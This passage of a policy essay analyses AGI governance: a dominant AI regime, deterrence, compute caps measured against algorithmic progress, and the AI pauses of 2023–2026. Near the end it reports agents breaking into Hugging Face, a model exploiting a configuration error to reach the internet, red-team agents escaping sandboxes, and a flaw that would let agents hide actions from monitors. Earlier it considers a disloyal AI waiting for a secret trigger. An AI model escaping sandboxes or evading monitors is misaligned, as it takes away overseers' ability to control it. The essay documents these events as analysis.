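An AGI that could stop all others would itself be dangerous. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents this as a dilemma. If an AGI able to dominate humanity has goals of its own, it may take over. If it does what people want, whoever controls it has more power than anyone can plausibly be trusted with. Better engineering could make a takeover less likely, but it would also make the AGI more useful to a tyrant.

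Goertzel thinks his Nanny would be much easier to make safe than an AI that keeps redesigning itself, because it would barely change. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggest that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems, according to the LessWrong wiki entry *Nanny AI*. The Nanny would still have to understand what people meant by its goals and act on them with almost unlimited power. Goertzel describes it as "somewhat" above human intelligence, but he compares the gap to the one between humans and apes, so its makers might struggle to judge its reasoning.

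Finnveden and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by using AI of roughly human ability. Its testers would be at least as capable as the system, so they could notice clues that might reveal the test to it and recognise a harmful plan. A disloyal system might still wait for a signal that the testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore supervise any system that met an unfamiliar input and examine its internal computations.

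They also think a dominant institution could use slow, expensive methods of making AI safe because it could ban less careful competitors. That is reasonable for an institution that is already dominant, but the first company or country to build AGI would have to trust its system during the race in order to win. If it waited until it was sure the system was safe, it might lose the lead that the plan depends on.

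### Rivals who act first

Other countries would have strong reasons to intervene before anyone became dominant. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it, which threatens its rivals, or lose control, which threatens everyone. Rivals have a motive for sabotage in both cases, which is the reasoning behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the proposal for deterrence through sabotage.

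Such deterrence depends on good intelligence about rivals' AI work, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that rivals could miss a decisive advance or mistake ordinary work for a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend deterrence against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, recalling its original premise that no superpower would stay passive while a rival made its lead insurmountable. That premise is plausible if the superpower sees what is happening, but the leader has its best chance of dominance when its rivals don't see its progress.

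Fear that the first developer of AGI will dominate its rivals could cause a war, even if such dominance is impossible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to AGI, particularly if the leader cannot credibly promise not to use AGI against its rivals.

### One dominant power or several

If nobody gets far enough ahead, several countries or companies may end up with AGI of similar strength. They could restrain one another, but none could force the others to stop building more. They would need an agreement to stop, and would face the same problems of trust and inspection that governments face before AGI exists.

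AGI might make such an agreement easier to keep. Finnveden and colleagues speculate that rival countries could jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise between them, then give those systems the military power to enforce it, so that neither side would have to trust the other's future leaders. The result would still be a singleton, though several countries would have created it together. Bostrom thinks a singleton created before anyone has a decisive advantage could share the benefits more fairly than one that a winner imposes.

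Having several powers in the world also gives some protection against bad government. Bostrom notes that when one state adopts a ruinous policy, others can overtake it, its people can leave, and reformers can point to a better example abroad. According to Caplan, Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A singleton removes these comparisons unless it deliberately keeps different societies within it. Bostrom writes that "all the eggs are in one basket" with a singleton, although he still thinks one will probably form eventually.

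A country that wins the race might not stay united either. Amadori and colleagues describe a possible "snap coup", in which an engineer or hacker inserts a secret way to control the AI and then uses it to seize power. An elected government could start a regime to prevent dangerous AGI and then lose control of that regime to a handful of people.

### Whether it would ever end

The most serious objection to using AGI this way is that a regime strong enough to stop every new AGI might also be able to prevent anyone from replacing it. Past rulers depended on people who could change their minds. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a regime could much more easily ensure that AI supporters stayed loyal permanently. The constitution of a world government could also last for an extremely long time without competition from other states, even if the major powers had set it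 up for good reasons. Sharing control at the beginning would therefore not be enough to make the regime temporary.

*Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, lists AGI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power among events that are "fairly likely" within our lifetimes and could have extremely lasting effects. It does not express confidence that they will happen. Robin Hanson, an economist sceptical of such arguments, points out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. That is a fair reply to claims that a regime could last forever, but competition so far in the future would not help people living under a bad one.

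Supporters can reply that a stable regime doesn't have to be rigid. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every kind of change except those its founders approve, such as changes that result from democratic votes or moral reflection. It could prevent a violent revolution and still accept the result of an election. The technology that would preserve a bad goal for centuries would preserve a rule for handing over power just as well, and if the AI systems really were loyal to the founding rules, they would follow it.

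But the founders would have to write the clause correctly the first time, and Goertzel's version shows how hard that is. His Nanny must eventually hand control to a more intelligent AI, but it must also prevent technologies that threaten its work. A more intelligent AI is the most obvious such technology, so the Nanny would have to decide which research to allow. If nobody has found a safe successor after 200 years, he suggests launching the Nanny again, perhaps with a better exit condition. His later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a Nanny that prevents more powerful AI forever. He asks what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw just after the launch, but he offers no remedy.

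Regular reviews would help if the reviewers could switch the system off or change its goals. That power would have to be shared among several independent groups, because a single holder could use it to take over. The power would also make the ban less secure, since anyone who gained control of enough of these groups could end the ban and start building AGI. The draft treaties also have conditions for lifting them, but the people who enforce a treaty can refuse to continue if a government ignores those conditions. People would lose that option if a dominant AI enforced the ban, unless its designers had deliberately kept it.

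A temporary regime could also become permanent gradually. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could start out stable enough to last a few decades, then make itself more stable as its technology and confidence improved. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that the regime's rulers make it permanent. Over Goertzel's 200 years, the chance that they do so at some point is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. The yearly figure is invented, but even a small yearly risk adds up, so a long deadline is a weak safeguard by itself. A shorter term would reduce this danger but leave less time to learn how to build the next AGI safely.

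## How long a compute limit lasts as algorithms and chips improve

A fixed compute cap weakens even if everyone obeys it, because algorithms and training data keep improving. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for a moratorium based on compute, concedes that a compute threshold may become unviable as advanced models get smaller and cheaper to build. How soon that happens depends mainly on the speed of algorithmic progress, and estimates of that speed differ widely.

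### The life of a fixed cap

Suppose the largest training run before a ban used R times as much compute as the cap allows, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a run at the cap does the work of a run g^t times larger with the old algorithms. It matches the old frontier when g^t equals R, which happens after

t = ln(R) ÷ ln(g) years.

The two draft treaties set a cap of 10^24 FLOP. A frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the rough estimate given earlier for GPT-6 Astra, is 500 times that, so R is 500. If g is 3, the cap lasts 6.21 ÷ 1.10, or about 5.7 years. The last column of the table applies the same formula to a cheater with 16 H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Those chips could do about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year.

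| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Until a run at the cap matches today's frontier | Until 16 H100s could match it with a year's work |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 years | 7.1 years |
| 6× | 3.5 years | 4.4 years |
| 10× | 2.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 16× | 2.2 years | 2.8 years |
| 60× | 1.5 years | 1.9 years |

These figures apply if research continues unhindered. They show when newly trained models would catch up with the best existing models, not when AGI would arrive.

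How long the cap lasts depends much more on g than on the exact size of the frontier run. If Astra took ten times the estimated compute, the cap would last 2.1 years longer with g at 3× a year, but only about seven months longer with g at 60×.

A cap closer to the frontier would not last as long. If the largest run before the ban was only ten times the cap, the cap would last 2.1 years at 3× and less than seven months at 60×. This fits the view in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably have to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Lowering the cap every year would help only briefly at 60×, because the cap would reach 10^22 FLOP, where Scher and colleagues' restrictions begin, in under 14 months.

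Better chips matter less than better algorithms. A faster chip makes operations cheaper but doesn't change how many a cap allows. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that computing performance per dollar rises by about 1.3× a year. At that rate, the computing power of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $135,000 five years later, so more people could afford a hidden cluster. Algorithms improving at 3× a year would cut the cost of training a given model by the same proportion in a little over 14 months.

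### Three measurements of algorithmic progress

The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, which people usually round to 3. The estimate comes from a statistical model of how performance improved with compute and over time, fitted to more than 200 language model evaluations.

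That figure covers only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, the lead author, admits in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this assumption is "clearly false" and that the true rate could therefore be substantially faster or slower.

Individual benchmarks are a poor way to follow progress over many years, because the best models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then related a model's capability, C, to its training compute, F:

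C = k × ln(F) + b.

Here k measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The value of k was estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. It averaged 0.168 across the three families. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

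This figure depends heavily on just 12 Llama models. The Llama 2 family gives about 4× a year, the Llama 3.1 family gives about 20×, and the full range is 1× to 50×. The researchers' central estimate rose to 9× when they followed the models with the best algorithms rather than the most capable models.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) measures something slightly different: how quickly others can reach a capability with less compute once one developer has reached it. Aaron Scher, who was also lead author on the draft agreement with the 10^24 cap, used models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several levels on the index, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor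 of nearly 60 a year in an average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted most.

Individual lines ranged from 2× to almost 30,000× a year. Most contained only a few models, so one unusually wasteful or efficient model could change the slope a lot. A commenter suspected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 had driven the result. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Overall, Scher expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

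The estimates differ partly because the later two include some improvements made after pre-training. Scher also includes distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a stronger one, while Ho and Denain's main estimate leaves out models known to have been made this way. Distillation can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute already used to train the original.

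Scher is right to count distillation when considering a cap, because models above the cap would still exist and developers could use them to train smaller ones unless the owners or the law prevented it. But developers could not use distillation to go far beyond the best existing model. Progress may therefore match the fastest rates only until capped developers return to today's frontier, and then slow.

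*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of about 3× or 4× a year. They agree less than they appear to, because one concerns pre-training compute, one is derived from the price of using openly available models, and one is a guess by Amodei. Epoch AI's best guess for all training is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. At 10× a year the cap would last 2.7 years, and the 80% interval implies a range of 1.6 to nine years.

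### Whether a cap would slow the algorithms too

All these rates come from years when developers were also greatly increasing their use of compute. If better algorithms depend on larger training runs, a cap would reduce g and so last longer than the table suggests.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular algorithmic improvements. Most of the changes made little difference. The main exception was the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM and whose advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

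The researchers then extrapolated to the much larger training runs of 2023 and could account for a 3,360× gain in efficiency since 2012, or 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from the transformer and a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data, both of which help more as models grow. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the gain might be only about 20×. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

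Their reasoning is easiest to see if developers keep the same design and only train larger models. The design then appears to become about 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, because its advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about 2×, so by that comparison the yearly gain is zero. Under a fixed compute cap, developers could no longer get the 63% by scaling up and would have to invent something new.

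This result is uncertain. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments also didn't test better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the recent gains. Companies spend billions of dollars on data, and models have recently improved without much growth in training compute. A compute cap would do little to stop a company from filtering text more carefully or commissioning better exercises to train its models on.

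Barnett, who works at the same institute as Scher, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He listed 36 innovations used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each one took to develop. The original transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training compute, although some of these needed many chips for short tests. About half could have been developed with only eight H100s, or with only the compute that OpenAI used to train its early model GPT-2.

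However, the compute used to develop a typical innovation is rising by about 2.5× a year. If that continued, the median innovation that needs significant compute would take 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and a cap at that level might start to slow research. Researchers could still stay under the cap by doing many smaller experiments, because the draft treaties cap each run separately, while Barnett counts all the runs in a project together.

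His count leaves out failed experiments, later tests on larger models and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI, so innovation could take more compute than the count suggests. But researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully, so some of the innovations that used more compute than a cap would allow might have been possible with less.

Barnett and Gundlach's results can both be right, because a method can take little compute to invent and still give most of its benefit at large scale. The transformer is an example. Researchers could keep inventing under a cap, but their inventions might be less useful. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) experimented with models of two sizes and found both innovations that depend on scale and innovations that don't. Methods that they expected to help at any scale produced a combined gain of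 up to 3.5×. Methods intended for large models made the smaller ones worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones.

A cap could also make good ideas harder to recognise. A researcher who can test a method only on small models might reject one that would work very well on larger models, or pursue one that would fail on them. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." On balance, a cap would probably slow algorithmic progress, but the experiments are too small to show by how much.

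An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose AGI requires 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best model, where effective compute means training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Suppose also that efficiency improves by 10× a year. Without a cap, if training compute grows by 4.1× a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models, developers reach AGI in 1.9 years. With training compute capped at 10^24 FLOP, they need 5.7 years, or 11.9 years if the cap also slows the yearly efficiency gain to 3×.

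Even a compute cap that steadily weakens could delay AGI by several years. The delay would be much shorter if AGI required little more than today's best models, and it could disappear if developers could get the remaining improvement without a large training run.

### Improvements after training

Some of the largest recent gains have come from teaching models to reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models improved on some mathematics and science tests by as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. Other techniques applied after pre-training usually had the same effect as increasing training compute by 5 to 30 times. If g is 3, another tenfold gain would shorten the life of the cap by 2.1 years. That gain would have to be in addition to the existing one, since today's frontier models already reason this way.

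Even Scher and colleagues' limit on further training would not cover extra inference, meaning more computing time for each task. *The Closing Window* suggests that dangerous amounts of extra inference might need large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. That monitoring would help only if dangerous tasks needed that much computing. Scher defends leaving inference out of the catch-up estimate by citing an experiment in which AI systems found ways to exploit software flaws for about $24 per success. A commenter replied that inference costs still matter for the hardest tasks models can do today.

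A dangerous model would also be hard to contain once it existed, because a few chips can run a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 to train. Deleting the model might not help, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival that no copies remain. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

### AI systems that improve algorithms

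A compute cap would become ineffective much sooner if AI systems took over algorithmic research. They could read papers, write code and design experiments through inference alone, so a limit on training wouldn't directly restrict them. Rules for tracking human researchers wouldn't cover them either.

Economists and forecasters often use a number, r, to describe the returns to research. Doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency also doubles when r = 1. If r is above 1, AI systems that improve their own algorithms could make progress faster and faster. If it is below 1, each improvement contributes less to the next, and progress slows down. Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1.

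Epoch AI finds two problems with these estimates. Many assume that efficiency has improved by only 3× a year, and assuming 10× instead would raise r several-fold. They also credit research with gains that may have come from larger training runs, which would make r look too high. Epoch AI's Ho thinks the need for compute makes an explosion of progress less likely, but still sees about a 15% chance that efficiency will improve 100,000-fold in a year. At that rate, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would last less than seven months.

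The cap itself might prevent such rapid progress if automated researchers needed large training runs to test their ideas, but they might not need large runs if they could make most of their progress by producing better data. A government that wants a cap to last would therefore be safer introducing it before AI can do this research than relying on a shortage of compute afterwards.

### What governments could not reverse

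*The Closing Window*, also by Barnett, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to undo.

| Area | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Operators defeat the monitoring of chips | Existing chips, or the production of new ones, become too hard to track | None |
| Training limits | None | Training spreads across many small clusters; research restrictions fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods or extra inference make the limits obsolete |
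| Dangerous models | None | None | Someone develops one; someone releases one; an AI that can survive without human help is released |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; states fail to deter violations | Society comes to depend on AI; the balance between countries changes | None |

Barnett describes how one of these things could lead to another, though he doesn't say in what order he expects them to happen. If states refuse inspections, research restrictions may fail. Algorithms would then keep improving until someone could build a dangerous model with little compute, and that model could later escape or be published. Governments could still agree to inspections later, but researchers would already know the better algorithms.

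These problems combine when developers train across many small clusters. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s, each small enough to avoid monitoring, could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about 18 days if they lost no time exchanging data. Real connections would slow them down, but AI companies and smaller groups are publishing more efficient methods for this kind of training. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he expects skilled operators might be able to hide it.

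He admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell in advance that a model will be dangerous. Because governments may lose control without clear warning, he wants them to track chips and keep the supply chain concentrated now, even if they have not decided to stop AI development. These steps would keep a ban possible at a modest cost. They would not slow algorithmic progress, which he thinks is among the hardest things to reverse.

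### What the estimates cannot settle

Companies rarely publish the training compute of their best models, so researchers estimate it or leave those models out. Scher, for instance, had no reliable figure for OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. The studies are also not independent, because Scher takes most of the compute figures from Epoch AI, and Ho led both of the other studies and wrote Epoch AI's review.

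Even less information is available about the training that follows pre-training. Scher assumes that this later training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for most models in the sample, but says that Grok 4 used a lot for it. If newer models use much more, some of their apparent gain in efficiency comes from extra compute that wasn't counted.

Benchmarks are another source of bias, because they can make algorithmic progress look faster than it is. Developers can train a model to do well on popular tests, and questions from older tests can end up in its training data, so newer models may look more capable than they are. The tests also favour mathematics and reasoning over the long, varied work that an AGI would have to do.

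Ho and colleagues assumed in 2025 that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, because they had too little data to check. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that this assumption is wrong, at least for the transformer. The rate at 10^24 FLOP could therefore differ from the rate in today's much larger runs. None of these studies measured how fast efficiency improves when developers have to stay at one scale for years.

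## What happened to AI development after the restrictions tried so far

No government or company has yet tried a general ban on creating frontier systems, but some have tried narrower restrictions. The United States has limited the chips that China can buy, Italy blocked ChatGPT for a month, and a US order led Anthropic to suspend a model it had already built. AI companies have also paused parts of their own training, held back finished models and, in one case, postponed a large training run.

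Each case allows a rough before-and-after comparison, but most of the restrictions lasted only days or weeks, while a frontier model takes months to train. Several companies also paused after something had gone wrong, when they were changing their security and plans, so it is hard to separate the effect of the pause from the effects of everything else happening at the time.

### American chip controls and the Chinese lag

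The longest-running case is the US export controls on AI chips. In October 2022 the US government began requiring licences to export the most powerful ones to China. The first rules applied to chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia designed two models with slower connections, the A800 and H800, that it could still sell there. The government restricted those too a year later, and Nvidia brought out a weaker chip, the H20. In April 2025 the government restricted the H20, then let sales resume that summer, and in December President Trump decided to license some better chips. Because the rules changed so often, there is no single date to use for a before-and-after comparison.

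The usual measure of the result is how far Chinese models trail American ones. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind the American frontier since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that models with public weights lagged by four to eight months. The two estimates partly cover the same systems, because most leading Chinese models have public weights. Amodei's estimate of a six-to-12-month lead, which WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* also reports, is similar, but he has a stake in the matter because he wants the United States to keep its export controls. The figures suggest that after four years of restrictions, China is still competing but has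 not caught up.

It is much harder to say how much of the lag comes from the controls. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first rules took effect, so it has no baseline from before them. Chinese companies might have trailed anyway because they started later and had less money to spend. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips rather than money.

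DeepSeek also shows how a company can adapt. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules, and its technical report describes software that made better use of the slow connections between them. Other companies got chips illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

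A rough calculation suggests that a shortage of chips could explain the size of the lag. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that about 75% of the computing power in its sample was in the United States and 15% in China, a ratio of five to one. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer with a fifth of the compute needs about 18 months to make up the difference. If it falls by a factor of ten, that takes about eight months, which is close to the measured lag. But the sample covers only a fraction of the world's AI computers, and Chinese developers also learn from American models, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

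The controls did not slow development of the most advanced AI, and their designers did not intend them to. A worldwide limit on chips might do more to slow AI development, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's ban was earlier and much smaller, but researchers measured its effects more carefully. On 31 March 2023 the country's data protection authority announced that OpenAI must stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after adding privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

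Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied the coding output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in other European countries that had no ban. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change elsewhere from the change in Italy to remove the effect of anything that affected all the countries at once. Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. They also found a significant increase in the use of tools for getting around internet blocks, including Tor, which hides a user's location.

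The size of the fall is doubtful. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same two economists, repeated the study with more than 36,000 users and did not find a general collapse. Less experienced programmers wrote slightly more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The evidence that people looked for workarounds doesn't depend on this result and is easier to believe, since anyone with a virtual private network could appear to be in another country.

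Italy's ban was on using a model, and OpenAI was not training its models there. It therefore provides little evidence about a ban on training, which a violator would need thousands of chips to break, rather than a cheap subscription. It is more relevant to proposals to outlaw possessing or using existing models. If one country did that alone, many of its residents would probably keep using them.

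### The suspension of Fable 5

In mid-2026 Anthropic suspended Fable 5, one of its most capable models, for about 18 days to comply with a US government order. In this case, the country that leads AI development restricted a frontier model made by one of its own companies.

The order's effect on later models is hard to see. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, which describes their abilities and risks, is dated June. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, published results for the newer Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Perhaps these newer models would have arrived a little sooner without the order. But the suspension applied to a system that Anthropic had already built, and taking a product offline doesn't require engineers to stop working on its successor. The suspension's clearest result was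 to show that the American government can get a leading model withdrawn quickly.

### What followed the 2023 letter

In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. No leading laboratory announced that it would join, and no government imposed a pause. In May, seven weeks after the letter, Google said it was training Gemini. Epoch AI later estimated that training the largest version took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice its estimate for GPT-4. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta released Llama 2, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI.

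It is less clear whether the letter influenced OpenAI. Altman said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, which sounds like what the signatories had asked for. But he also criticised the letter for lacking technical detail, and OpenAI had just finished its largest model, so it might have waited before starting the next one anyway.

AI capability grew more slowly just after the letter than it did later, but this more likely reflects the technology than the letter. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, or between nine and ten points a year, which is slower than the later pace. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to about April 2024, long after the six months the letter requested were over, and it coincided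 with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering.

The letter failed to stop training, though it may have had other effects, such as on public opinion or on governments' willingness to discuss the risks.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The voluntary pauses of 2026 were short. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week later. Outsiders cannot tell whether the pause delayed Astra, because they don't know what launch date OpenAI had originally planned.

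A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This pause was broader than the first and covered internal use of the most capable models as well as training. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after tightening security and barring internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models both restarted on that date. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, so for three weeks neither the public nor a treaty partner relying on public announcements would have had confirmation that its most advanced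 training was running again.

The 11 days seem to have been useful for security. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the isolated environments, or sandboxes, in which it trains and tests its models. According to The Tribune, the agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that a lot of web software uses. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses before training resumed and found no easy route to the internet that agents could use while evading its monitors.

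Outside checks were less reassuring. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, said on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

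OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This cost more than an 11-day pause, because the company had already paid to develop the model. But withholding a model doesn't remove it from the company's computers, and OpenAI soon had another one on sale. Deccan Chronicle's *Google Introduces New Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* (2026) describes Google comparing its new model with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, so Sol was available by 20 November. Sol's higher version number doesn't necessarily mean that it is more capable than Astra.

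### Anthropic's pauses and its postponed training run

Anthropic said on 31 August, in a post titled *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside organisations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated training tasks) for several weeks. It released Fable 5.1 the next day and Opus 5.5 three weeks later. It had probably finished most of the training for Fable 5.1 before the pause, and it could have kept training in its safer environments throughout.

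Anthropic made a bigger decision in the autumn, when it moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. The delay is at least six weeks, and the company said it might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company has moved dozens of technical staff from teams that train and run models to safety and security, and is now moving more than 100 others. It has also set up restricted computing clusters to protect its model weights and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. These steps show effort, but nobody has yet published evidence that they will make the next model safer.

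Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says more narrowly that the company is delaying some of them until it is better at detecting misuse. The narrower account fits the facts better, since Anthropic kept updating its top models during the same months.

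Outsiders cannot check the delay either. According to the blog Tech Trenches, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. Tech Trenches still thinks the company moved something. Anthropic had already told investors, in the stock market prospectus it filed on 26 October, that it had put off pre-training a new model by more than a month, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. This supports the claim that a delay happened but doesn't show what Anthropic lost by it. Investors were not visibly alarmed. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of Amodei's essay, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

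People disagree most about how much time the delay gained. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate from the AI Futures Project's model that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low, but even a week would be only a sixth of the delay.

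The gap between 42 days and three days is plausible because Anthropic postponed one stage of the work and continued the rest. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports Amodei's admission that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. If researchers find a better method in December, they can use it in a run that starts in January, but it might have come too late for a run that started in November. Amodei and Lifland are also measuring different things. A company can lose six weeks in the market while the date of some dangerous capability hardly changes, because that date depends on years of work by many people.

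The same forecasters expect Anthropic's 14-day wait to slow development more, because it applies to every generation of models. If the company kept the rule the whole time AI was taking over AI research, they predict a median delay of about two weeks in fully automating that research and four weeks in automating nearly all white-collar work.

### Releases before and after the September call

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published his first essay calling for companies to slow down (Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). Altman and Musk supported the call within hours or days. Any slowdown in the industry's releases after that should be visible in the release dates.

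Google's announcement, Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), is dated 18 November. Two of the earlier dates come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Anthropic's system card. Most of the others come from press reports, and the date for Opus 5 is the date of its ARC Prize results.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 24 July | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 |
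| 12 August | xAI | Grok 4.6 |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 2 September | Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers first |
| **12 September** | | **Amodei's call to slow down** |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| By 29 September | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| 30 September | Google | Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first |
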